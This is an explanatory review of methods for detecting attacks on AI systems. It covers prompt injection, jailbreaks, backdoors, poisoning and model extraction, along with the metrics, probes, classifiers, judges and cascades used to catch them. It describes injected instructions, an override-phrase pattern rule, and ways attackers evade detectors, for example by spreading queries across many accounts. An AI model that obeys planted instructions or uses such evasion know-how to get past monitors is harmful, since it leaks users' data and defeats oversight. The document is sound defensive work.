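# Detecting attacks on AI systems: which methods exist, how they compare, and why few are tested under real conditions

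## What attacks on AI systems are and how detection is measured

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning model misbehave, to copy it, or to extract private information from it, by exploiting how it learns from data and responds to inputs. AI systems also face ordinary cyberattacks, which might use a stolen password or a bug in a web server. Attacks on the model itself need separate defences because there is often no faulty line of code to repair. One such defence is a detector, which checks an input, output, query sequence, dataset or model for signs of an attack.

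Research on attacking AI systems is older than chatbots. In 2004 researchers showed that small changes to an email could defeat the simple statistical models then used as spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted between 2021 and July 2024. It is the March 2025 edition of the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains, and most of the vocabulary below comes from it.

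### The attack classes

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The standard illustration is a stop sign with small changes that a driver would ignore but that make a car's vision system classify it as a speed limit sign. NIST calls the attack that produces such inputs *evasion*.

*Data poisoning* is tampering with training data to change what the trained model does. In several campaigns around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to mistrain its spam filter, so that later malicious mail would pass. The filter kept learning from new messages, so the attackers only needed to be able to send email.

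A *backdoor*, or trojan, is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a trigger is present. A face-recognition model with a backdoor could pass every ordinary accuracy test but misidentify anyone wearing a particular pair of earrings. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, and a supplier can plant one if they control the model's parameters or training code.

Two further classes of attack target language models. *Prompt injection* uses instructions that divert a model from its task. It is indirect when the attacker plants the instructions in content the model reads. For example, an email assistant might open a message that tells it to forward the user's other mail to a stranger. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. A *jailbreak* is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce what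 its developer trained it to refuse, such as directions for making a weapon. The difference matters for detection because a jailbreak usually contains a request that would be objectionable from anyone, whereas the assistant's owner might legitimately ask it to forward an email, so that instruction is an attack only because of its source.

*Model extraction* is copying a model's abilities by querying it many times and training another model on the answers. For example, a competitor of a machine translation company could open a normal account, submit a few million sentences and train its own model on the translations. (NIST defines the term more broadly, to include any recovery of a model's architecture or parameters.) *Membership inference* is finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, anyone who could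 show that a person's record was in the training data would learn that person's diagnosis. In both attacks, each individual query can look normal.

| Attack | When it acts | What the attacker controls | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | In use | The input | A wrong prediction |
| Data poisoning | In training | Part of the training data | A worse model, or errors on chosen cases |
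| Backdoor | Planted in training, triggered in use | Training data and later inputs, or the model itself | Chosen behaviour on demand |
| Prompt injection | In use | The prompt, or a document or web page the model reads | Hijacked actions, leaked data, disrupted service |
| Jailbreak | In use | The prompt | Forbidden output |
| Model extraction | In use | Queries | A copy of the model |
| Membership inference | In use | Queries | A fact about a person or record |

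Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack they know everything about it, in a black-box attack they have little beyond the ability to send queries, and gray-box attacks fall in between. White-box attacks are often unrealistic, but researchers use them to test a system in the worst case.

### Detecting, preventing and limiting damage

Suppose the email assistant from the example above receives the planted instruction. Prevention means the instruction has no effect, perhaps because the developer trained the model to give the message's text less authority than the user's request. Detection means some component flags the message. A company can also limit the damage by setting permissions so that even a hijacked assistant needs a person's approval to send mail outside the firm. Vassilev and colleagues describe all three approaches for prompt injection.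 Because no current measure gives full protection, they suggest that application designers build on the assumption that injection remains possible.

The same division between prevention and detection applies to the other classes. A developer can prevent some poisoning by checking that downloaded data matches the publisher's cryptographic fingerprint, and can look for poisoned samples in the data that arrives. In adversarial training, developers add adversarial examples with correct labels to the training data. This is prevention because, if it works, the model classifies the altered stop sign correctly without anyone having to notice the attack. Detection can still be useful after an attack succeeds, because forensic methods can trace a poisoned model's errors to the samples that caused them.

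A detector can stop an attack only if its verdict leads to an action, such as blocking a request, asking the user a question, suspending an account or discarding a dataset. The quality of the detector's verdicts and the security of the whole system are therefore measured separately, with different metrics.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors give each case a score and flag those above a threshold the operator chooses. The *true-positive rate*, or recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless cases. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are attacks, which matters to whoever investigates the alarms.

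The *attack success rate* measures the whole system. It is the share of attempts or tasks in which the attacker reaches their goal, and it can change a lot depending on which of the two is counted. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attempts and every missed attempt succeeds. The success rate per attempt is then 10%. If the attacker can try ten times at each task and the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of tasks. Real attempts are not independent, so the rate per task will be higher if the attacker learns from each failure and lower if they repeat the same text.

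Researchers can compare detectors without choosing a threshold by plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, *ROC-AUC*, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless case. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

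ROC-AUC is a poor guide to performance in use. It gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, but an operator who can tolerate false alarms on at most 1% of harmless requests can only use the detector at rates up to 1%. A detector that catches no attacks at false-positive rates up to 1% and every attack above that would have a ROC-AUC of 0.99 but be useless to this operator.

Actual detectors show a milder form of the same problem. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several prompt-injection detectors and tested them on datasets from other sources. One was a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a small language model often used to classify text. On 1,993 attacks and 1,993 harmless prompts, it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.84, but its recall was only 10% at a 1% false-positive rate and 47% at a 10% rate.

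The ranking of two detectors can also change with the metric. On a smaller set, whose harmless prompts contained wording typical of attacks, a simple model based on word frequencies had a ROC-AUC of 0.92, against 0.88 for DeBERTa, a relative of RoBERTa. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, the simple model caught 23% of the attacks and DeBERTa caught 35%. This reversal is uncertain because the set had only 339 harmless prompts, so a 1% rate means about three false positives, and DeBERTa's recall varied widely over three training runs. All these detectors were also trained on only 694 prompts, so the figures don't measure what a well-resourced developer could achieve. They do show that ROC-AUC is not a substitute for recall at a stated false-positive rate.

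### Why rare attacks make precision hard

Even a good recall and a low false-positive rate can add up to a detector that is almost always wrong when it raises an alarm. The reason is the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are attacks. Writing *b* for the base rate,

precision = (recall × *b*) / (recall × *b* + false-positive rate × (1 − *b*)).

If 100 of one million requests are attacks, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which makes about 10,000 false alarms. Its precision is 90 out of roughly 10,090, or about 0.9%, so an analyst would open more than a hundred alarms, on average, to find one attack.

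Better recall hardly helps, since precision would rise only to about 1% even if the detector caught all 100 attacks. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.05% helps much more, reducing false alarms to about 500 and raising precision to about 15%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one flagged request in every 11,000 harmless ones.

The argument comes from intrusion detection, an older field that looks for break-ins using computer logs. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (a 2000 journal article extending a 1999 conference paper) begins with a medical test. The test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, which surprises most people because they overlook how rare the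 disease is.

Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, about 66% of alarms would be real. At one in 1,000, the figure drops to about 2%. The traffic numbers were assumptions, as was the number of false alarms that the one security officer on duty would tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on that tolerance and relied on studies of power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most operators stop trusting a device once half its alarms are false. The arithmetic does not depend on these assumptions, and it also applies to AI systems wherever harmless use far outnumbers attacks.

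A detector's precision on a typical test set is a poor guide to its precision on traffic where attacks are rare. Half of the prompts in the larger set that Akinrele and Gowda used were attacks. A detector with 10% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of about 91% on such a set, but only about 0.1% on traffic where one request in 10,000 is an attack.

### Static and adaptive tests

A *static test* uses a fixed set of attacks made without regard to the detector. An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker has revised to defeat the defence being tested. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, and they give a fair estimate of recall against people who reuse known attacks. They reveal little about how a detector would handle an attacker who notices what gets blocked and tries something else. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attacks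 and then failed against stronger ones, and they want researchers to try to break the defences they propose. A weakness of adaptive tests is that their results depend on the attacker's skill, time and number of queries. A successful attack shows that the defence can fail, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the attacker had too little time or too few queries, so adaptive results need to be reported with the attacker's access and effort.

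### What "real-world conditions" means

Most published tests take place in a laboratory. *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, written for the British government by Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues, reviewed 415 documents from 2013 to 2023, including 323 academic papers. Among the papers on attacks and threats, 60% presented white-box attacks and 25% assumed an attacker who could easily interfere with training. The review found no evaluation of a defence "in the wild"; the closest were a few studies that used realistic testbeds or simulators. The papers came from leading academic venues, so the review would not include tests that companies ran privately.

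A test resembles real-world conditions to the extent that it has real traffic, rare attacks, attackers who respond, realistic costs and delays, and a measure of what happens in the whole system.

Testing on real traffic matters because harmless users write stranger prompts than those in harmless test sets. For example, a security engineer may paste a known attack into a chatbot to ask how it works. When Akinrele and Gowda gave their word-frequency detector extra flags for typical attack phrases, its ROC-AUC on the set with suspicious-looking harmless prompts fell from 0.92 to 0.78. This is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a detector was built on and the data it is used on. Attacks must also be as rare in the test as in real use, or the tester must recalculate precision for the true base rate, as above.

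Attackers do respond, as the Gmail campaigns show, but not always in the way researchers expect. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake sites built to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made them with simple methods, not the mathematical optimisation that dominates the academic literature. A test built only from sophisticated attacks could therefore miss the attacks people actually use.

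Detection takes computing time, since some defences run the model several times for each prompt, and it takes time for people to review the alarms. Delay matters most for agents, which are AI systems that take actions with software tools. If a detector flags an attack after an agent has sent an email, it is too late to stop the email, and the alarm can only help people deal with the consequences.

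The operator ultimately wants to know the consequences in the whole system, including whether attackers reached their goals and how much legitimate work the detector interrupted. A missed injection in a chatbot with no tools may produce a silly answer, while the same miss in an agent with access to a mailbox may leak the mailbox's contents. Few tests can have all five features. Shadow deployment, running a detector on live traffic and recording its verdicts without acting on them, provides real users and the true base rate at no risk to the service. But it blocks nothing, so attackers have no reason to change what they do.

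## How detectors screen inputs, outputs and queries

A detector attached to a running system can read the input, the model's internal calculations, the output or the history of earlier queries. Which of these it reads affects how much it can detect and how soon. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, sorts detectors by whether they act before, during or after the model generates its answer. It also measures how much they delay the answer for the user and how much extra memory they use on the graphics processors that run the model.

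An input check can block an attack before the model does any work, but it can't take the model's response into account. An output check examines the actual response, but by then the user has either waited for it or begun to read it. One compromise is to check the response in batches while the model is still generating it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this with the prompt and response together, because some harmful responses look harmless without the prompt.

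### Pattern rules

The simplest detector compares each input with a list of text patterns, usually written as regular expressions, and flags any match. A rule might match any sentence in which a verb like "disregard" comes within a few words of "instructions". This takes almost no computing time, and an analyst can see exactly which rule caused an alarm. Rules are also quick to add. Developers can add a scanner to LlamaFirewall, an open-source toolkit that Meta uses in production, by writing a regular expression or a prompt for a language model (Chennabasappa and Nikolaidis).

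Pattern rules depend on attackers reusing familiar wording. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) ran only the pattern rules from his own open-source detector on 8,276 attacks from three public collections. The rules caught about 92% of explicit attempts to override instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler planted instructions that lacked such wording.

A perplexity filter flags improbable text. A language model assigns each token (a word or part of a word) a probability given the tokens before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability. Strings that an algorithm has optimised to cause a jailbreak often look like gibberish, so their perplexity is high. Wang and colleagues point out that the method detects only unreadable attacks of this kind. An attack in fluent English has normal perplexity, so the filter misses it. The filter may also flag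 harmless text that has high perplexity, such as a part number or a line of unusual code.

### Fine-tuned text classifiers

A text classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can catch some paraphrased attacks that no rule covers. Developers usually fine-tune (further train) a small language model such as DeBERTa on attacks and harmless prompts. The resulting classifier turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) and uses it to compute the probability that the text is an attack.

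Prompt Guard 2 is a well-known classifier that Meta released in 2025. According to its model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, it labels a prompt malicious only if the prompt explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to work. The first version also had a label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped that label as too broad to be useful. A polite request to forward some emails, planted in text the model reads, could therefore fall outside the classifier's definition of malicious.

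The classifier takes about 92 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU to check 512 tokens, the most it can read at once, and a smaller version takes 19. Meta advises developers to split longer texts into segments and scan them in parallel, but each extra segment adds another chance of a false alarm. A 100,000-token report fills about 196 segments. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless segments, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 18% of harmless reports of that length (1 − 0.999¹⁹⁶).

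Classifiers can also mistake individual words for evidence of an attack. Words such as "ignore" are more common in attacks than in harmless prompts, so a classifier might flag a programmer who asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) developed a way to reduce this bias in a classifier they later renamed PIGuard. They trained it on about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 injections, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. Li and Liu had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences containing these tokens and added the sentences to the training data. The procedure corrects biases towards individual tokens, but it would not reveal a bias towards a phrase or a document format.

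### A language model as judge

A larger language model can act as a judge, assessing suspicious text according to the developer's instructions. The operator can change what counts as an attack by editing those instructions, without further training. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes a judge that screens prompts to public-service chatbots in Singapore. The judge reads the whole conversation because a series of messages can amount to an attack even if each one looks innocent.

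Following its instructions, the judge first sets aside any fictional or academic framing to isolate the actual request. It then places the request in a category, such as a formatting command, a general factual question or a request for detailed harmful methods. Next, it writes a draft verdict and a short critique, considering whether an apparent attack could be an ordinary command in forceful language. Finally, it gives a verdict with high, medium or low confidence, which software converts into one of six scores from 0 (safe, high confidence) to 1 (attack, high confidence). With only six possible scores, an operator has few thresholds to choose from and cannot set the false-positive rate precisely.

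Because of all this writing, the model in live use took about 1.5 seconds per prompt, against 0.04 seconds for the small classifiers that Le and colleagues tested. That delay might be acceptable once per question in a chatbot, but an agent that reads fifty web pages would be delayed by 75 seconds if it had to wait for a separate judgement on each. The method also assumes that the judge will assess the text and not obey it, but the judge is itself a language model and has the same basic weakness as the model it protects.

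### Known-answer checks

A known-answer check makes use of that weakness. The detector generates a secret random string, the key, and tells a language model to repeat the key while ignoring the text that follows. It then appends the document under suspicion. If the reply contains the key, the detector treats the document as clean. If the key is missing, some instruction in the document has probably diverted the model. In symbols, the detector flags a document *x* when

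*k* ∉ *g*(*s* ‖ *x*),

where *g* is the detection model, *s* is the instruction containing the key *k*, and ‖ means joining two texts.

An ordinary model may miss an attack because it resists a planted instruction that the assistant would have followed, or raise a false alarm because it fails to repeat the key after a harmless document. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) therefore fine-tunes the detection model to be more vulnerable to injection, which makes the detector more sensitive. This does no harm because the model has no tools and is used for nothing else.

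The training is a game between two sides. In each round, an algorithm first adjusts the planted texts so that the detection model still repeats the key while the assistant's model carries out the attacker's task. Training then updates the detection model to minimise

−(average loss on planted texts) + β × (average loss on clean texts).

The loss is low when the model outputs the key. The first term therefore rewards the model for omitting the key when a document contains an injection, and the second rewards it for repeating the key when the document is clean. The constant β sets the balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

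DataSentinel requires one additional language model call for each document; Liu and colleagues used a model with seven billion parameters. The method relies on the assumptions that the attacker doesn't know the key and that the injection introduces a different task. The second assumption can fail when, for example, an assistant's job is to detect spam posts and a spammer words a post so that the assistant labels it "not spam". The post contains no competing task, so the detection model may well repeat the key. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DataSentinel is less effective in such cases, which resemble adversarial examples more than injections.

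### Probes on internal activations

The detectors described so far need a second model or a separate set of rules. A *probe* is a small classifier that reuses calculations the protected model has already done.

A language model processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a vector, typically thousands of numbers long, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream and its values *activations*. By the middle layers, the vector for a token also carries information about the text before it. The simplest probe, a linear probe, computes

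score = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*).

Here *h* is the activation vector for one token at one chosen layer. The vector *w* contains a weight for each number in *h*, and *w*·*h* is the sum of those numbers multiplied by their weights. The constant *b* shifts the total, and sigmoid(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it to a score between 0 and 1. If *h* were just (2, −1), with *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −1, the total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the score about 0.82.

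Developers find *w* and *b* by running labelled examples through the model, recording the activations and fitting a logistic regression to them, which leaves the model unchanged. A linear probe works only if the activations for attacks and harmless inputs lie mostly on opposite sides of a flat boundary. The probe needs a few thousand multiplications per token, compared with billions for the model. Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so a company that rents a model through an online interface cannot add its own probe. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes (2025)* found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, but left open whether activations contain any information that a monitor could not get from the text.

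A linear probe gives one score per token, and the detector must combine these scores into a verdict. Averaging works badly on long inputs. Suppose ten consecutive tokens of a harmful request each have a raw score (before the sigmoid) of +5, and the other 99,990 tokens in the prompt each have −1. The average is −0.9994, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens would give +5, but a long harmless prompt contains thousands of such stretches, and any of them could cause a false alarm.

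In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. A probe that relied on its highest-scoring tokens missed none but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. Their chosen design, which takes the maximum of weighted averages over short windows, missed 3% of the attacks and flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts.

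Other probes carry information forward from token to token. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one with about 350,000 parameters that updates a summary of the conversation at every token. The researchers labelled short passages rather than whole conversations so that the score would rise at a harmful request, fall if the model refused and rise again if it later began to help. With 64 simultaneous users and an extra GPU for the probe, the system's output fell by only 0.6%. The probe detects cyber misuse, not prompt injection, and a planted instruction to forward an email may contain nothing it would flag.

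### Whether internal signals track the presence or the success of an injection

A document can contain a planted instruction, or injection, that has no effect on the model. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested whether internal signals track an injection's presence or its success. They adapted five methods to two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and gave each model 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless inputs in the same format. Other language models judged that Qwen materially followed the planted instruction in 800 cases and Gemma in 569.

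Two of the methods concern *attention* or *role*. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs other tokens when it updates each token's vector. Role is the category the model assigns to a piece of text, such as system instruction or tool output. The table gives the ROC-AUC for telling successful injections from harmless inputs, and for telling failed injections from the same harmless inputs.

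| Method | What it measures | Qwen: successful | Qwen: failed | Gemma: successful | Gemma: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Whether the activations at the last prompt token resemble those of injected prompts | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| J-lens | Attack-related concepts in the activations | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving away from the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
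| Role probe | Whether planted text resembles a system instruction internally | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Exposure probe | Signs, just before the response, that the model has met an injection | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

For both models, PIShield and J-lens were better at detecting injections that failed, and the other three detectors were better at detecting those that succeeded. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection produces a strong sign that the model has recognized it, and is also easy for the model to reject. Attention Tracker measures something closer to the attacker's influence on the response, since a model that follows a planted instruction has to draw on it.

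Which detector looks best can depend on whether all injections are counted or only those that worked. On all Gemma injections together, PIShield had a ROC-AUC of 0.94 and Attention Tracker 0.71, but Attention Tracker was better on the injections that worked. Suppose 40 of 100 injections would succeed without a detector. A detector that catches 54 of the 60 that would fail and 20 of the 40 that would succeed has a recall of 74%, but it prevents only half of the attacks that would have succeeded.

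The explanation for this pattern is less certain than the pattern itself. The exposure probe was trained to detect whether an injection was present, yet it ranked successful injections above failed ones, so the training target alone cannot explain the split. Successful and failed injections may also have differed in wording, length or type. Gupta and Tembey had replaced 53 failed injections for Qwen and 234 for Gemma with strengthened versions that worked, which could have added to such differences. They tested only two models of similar size and one prompt format, and they altered some of the methods to fit that format. ROC-AUC is also a poor measure of recall at a low false-positive rate. The results are good evidence that evaluators should report successful and failed injections separately, but weaker evidence about which method to use.

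### Why an instruction in a document is not always an attack

Many injection detectors look for instructions in places that should contain only data, but useful documents often contain instructions too. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker. The checker might reply "simplify complex sentences", an instruction from an outside source that is also what the user wanted. The same sentence could be an attack if the user had asked the assistant to copy a contract without changing a word. A detector that reads only the tool's reply cannot tell these cases apart.

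AlignSentinel therefore compares the new text with the instruction that has higher priority. For a tool's reply this is the user's request, and for a user's prompt it is the developer's system prompt. The detector sorts the text into three classes:

- a misaligned instruction, which tries to override the intended task;
- an aligned instruction, which is consistent with the task;
- no relevant instruction.

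Only the misaligned class counts as an attack.

AlignSentinel makes the comparison using attention weights, which each attention head in each layer of a language model calculates separately. It pairs every token in the new text with every token in the higher-priority instruction and collects each pair's weight from every head in every layer. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads would give 1,024 numbers per pair. The simpler version of the detector averages each of these numbers over all pairs and passes the results to a small neural network, which chooses among the three classes. The better version processes each pair before averaging, so a few unusual pairs are less likely to be lost.

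Jia and colleagues found that misaligned text had lower attention to the higher-priority instruction than the other two classes. They also found that a detector trained on three classes detected misaligned instructions better than one trained on two. Aligned and misaligned instructions can use similar words, and the extra class trains the network to separate them. AlignSentinel made almost no errors on their own test set, which a language model had written. On the same set, DataSentinel wrongly flagged 48% of harmless tool replies in the entertainment category but almost none in shopping or messaging.

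The approach requires access to the model's attention weights and a clear statement of the intended task, which can be hard to get. If a user tells an assistant to "deal with my inbox", a message with instructions to pay an invoice could be part of the task or an attack. The message and the user's request may not be enough to tell which, so the detector would also need information about whom the user trusts and what the user normally pays for.

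### How a cascade cuts cost

Operators can save compute with a two-stage *cascade*, in which a lightweight detector screens every request and sends only suspicious ones to a better, more compute-intensive detector. Many false positives are acceptable in the first stage because it does not block anyone.

Suppose the first stage uses one unit of compute per request and sends 10% of traffic to the second stage, which uses three units per request. For one million requests, the cascade uses 1,000,000 + (100,000 × 3) = 1.3 million units, 57% less than the 3 million needed to run the second stage on everything. These proportions come from a system that Cunningham and colleagues built, in which the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total compute. Most of the remaining compute therefore goes to screening harmless traffic. If a probe that uses almost no compute replaced the first stage and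 sent on the same share, the total would fall to about 0.3 million units, 90% less than running the second stage on everything.

A cascade also combines the errors of its two stages. If the first sends on 98% of attacks and the second flags 90% of those, the cascade's recall is 0.98 × 0.90, or about 88%. If the first sends on 10% of harmless requests and the second wrongly flags 1% of those, the overall false-positive rate is 0.1%. The second stage's error rates must be measured on the cases that the first sends on. These are harder than average, so rates measured on ordinary traffic would probably be too optimistic. Savings also depend on the traffic. If a new group of users caused the first stage to send on half of all requests, the cost in the original example would rise from 1.3 to 2.5 million units.

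Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds for the first stage, so their cascade accepts requests with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower weighted error than using either detector alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. A cascade can outperform its stronger detector if the two make different mistakes, because the probe's very low or very high scores then correctly classify some requests that the language model would get wrong.

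### Detecting altered images

Detectors of adversarial examples look for signs that the classification is fragile or that the activations are unusual, because an altered image contains no planted instructions to find.

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2018) presents a detector that tests whether a classifier's prediction is fragile. The detector makes simplified copies of the image, for example by reducing the number of colours or smoothing neighbouring pixels. It runs the classifier on the original and on each copy. For each copy, it adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and those for the original. If the largest total exceeds a threshold, it flags the image. For example, a classifier might choose between "stop" and "speed limit". For an ordinary stop sign, its probabilities might change from (0.97, 0.03) to (0.95, 0.05) after smoothing, a total difference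 of 0.04. For an altered sign, they might change from (0.10, 0.90) to (0.80, 0.20), a total difference of 1.40.

The test works only if simplification removes the attacker's changes but preserves what the classifier needs to recognise the object. Smoothing could leave a large sticker intact, and it might remove fine detail that the classifier needs from a harmless image. Each simplified copy also requires another run of the classifier, so using three copies takes about four times as much computation as classifying the original alone.

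Statistical tests on activations need only the original run. Lee and colleagues proposed a widely used version in 2018. Before deployment, the developer records activations for correctly labelled training images and calculates the average vector μ for each class, along with a matrix Σ that describes how the activations normally vary around those averages. For a new image with activations *h*, the detector calculates

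distance = (*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)

for each class and takes the smallest value. The matrix makes a deviation count for more in directions where normal images vary little. A large distance means that the image does not resemble the training images of any class.

Some detectors that check a model's internal activations assume that normal activations form one compact cluster per class and that attacks fall outside all of them. But a stop sign half covered in snow might also fall outside if the training images were taken in summer. The detector measures how unusual an image is, so the operator has to decide whether unusual images are rare enough, or dangerous enough, to treat as attacks.

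### Monitoring sequences of queries

Since each query in model extraction can look normal, detectors examine the pattern formed by many queries from the same user.

PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, analyzes the distances between a user's queries. For each new query, it measures the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same user that the model put in the same class. It then flags the user if these distances depart too far from a bell curve. The idea is that natural images differ by varying amounts, while some extraction methods create artificial queries by making similar changes to earlier ones, which makes the distances bunch together. An attacker who has a large collection of natural images and only asks for their labels does not produce this pattern.

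In 2019, Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed *stateful detection* to catch attackers who search for an adversarial example through repeated queries. Such an attacker often sends many slightly different versions of one image. The detector stores a compact summary of each query, measures the average distance from a new query to its nearest stored neighbours, and flags the account if that average is very small. The same technique can detect model extraction that relies on near-duplicates, but copying a model usually works better with varied queries, which are far apart.

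Similar monitoring is possible for language models. Munirathinam's detector keeps a running average of the suspicion scores for each source's inputs and becomes stricter with a source whose inputs repeatedly score close to the threshold. In his test, ten such inputs caused it to block a later one that it would otherwise have allowed.

All three monitors must link queries that come from the same attacker. Suppose a detector flags an account after 50 near-duplicates, and an attack needs 5,000. A single account would exceed the limit, but 200 accounts could each send 25 and stay below it. The operator could compare queries across all accounts, but this would require more storage and computation and intrude further on users' privacy. It would also increase false positives, because thousands of unrelated people ask a translation service for the same common phrases. The operator could also make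 accounts more expensive or harder to open, which would hinder attackers but not detect them.

Membership inference often leaves even less to detect. In the hospital example, the attacker could submit one patient's record and compare the model's confidence with what they would expect from a model that had never seen that record. A doctor might submit the same record for a legitimate reason, and the comparison that distinguishes the attack takes place on the attacker's own computer. When the model returns only a label and no confidence value, some versions of the attack send many altered copies of a record, which a stateful detector might flag. Against a single ordinary query, developers have to rely on prevention, such as returning less detailed answers or using differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the model.

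## How detectors inspect training data and finished models

A developer can look for data poisoning and backdoors before a system goes into use. If it trained the model itself, it can search the training data for poisoned examples. Companies that download a model usually have only its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and must analyse those or experiment with the model. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that tested backdoor detectors on hidden sets of models, concentrated on finished models because many organisations never see the original data. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes two main families of detector, weight analysis and trigger inversion.

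### Finding a poisoned subgroup in training data

Suppose an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticker to a training set and labels them "speed limit". The model learns to recognise real speed limit signs by their usual features and the poisoned ones by the sticker, so the two groups may produce different activations. Two detectors published in 2018 look for a subgroup within a class whose activations differ from the rest.

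The first comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. The developer trains a model on the suspect data and records each image's activations R(x) in a late layer. For each class, the detector subtracts the average R̄ and finds the direction *v* along which the activations vary most. It then gives each image the score

score = ((R(x) − R̄)·*v*)².

A subgroup far from the rest of the class increases the class's spread in that direction, so its members score highly. If 95 images lie at 0 along *v* and five lie at 10, the average is 0.5, so the 95 each score 0.25 and the five each score 90.25. The developer removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the model.

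Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where each μ is a group's average activation vector, ε is the poisoned share of the class, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If 5% of the class is poisoned, the averages must be about 11σ apart. At 1%, the distance rises to about 24σ. The method may work at shorter distances too, but the formula shows why small subgroups are harder to find. Small subgroups can be enough for an attacker: in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of computer code, attacks that poisoned only 1% of the data always succeeded.

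Tran and colleagues tested their detector on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Their simulated attacker could change the training data but did not train the model. With 250 mislabelled images, the attacker could make the model misclassify about 90% of images containing the trigger. After the developer removed the suspicious images and retrained, the misclassification rate fell to within 1% of the rate for a model trained on clean data.

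The method discards a lot of harmless data. The developer has to guess the largest possible number of poisoned images, and the published algorithm removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a limit of 250 and ten classes, it removes 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 are harmless. That loss may be acceptable when data is plentiful. The algorithm also removes the same number of images from a clean dataset, so the developer can't use it to find out whether an attack took place.

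The second detector, activation clustering, does try to answer that question. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, compress the activations for each class to a few dimensions and split them into two clusters. The clustering algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the detector needs a further test. Chen and colleagues suggest three:

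- Compare the sizes of the clusters. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, whereas a class with 10% poisoned examples should split about 10 to 90.
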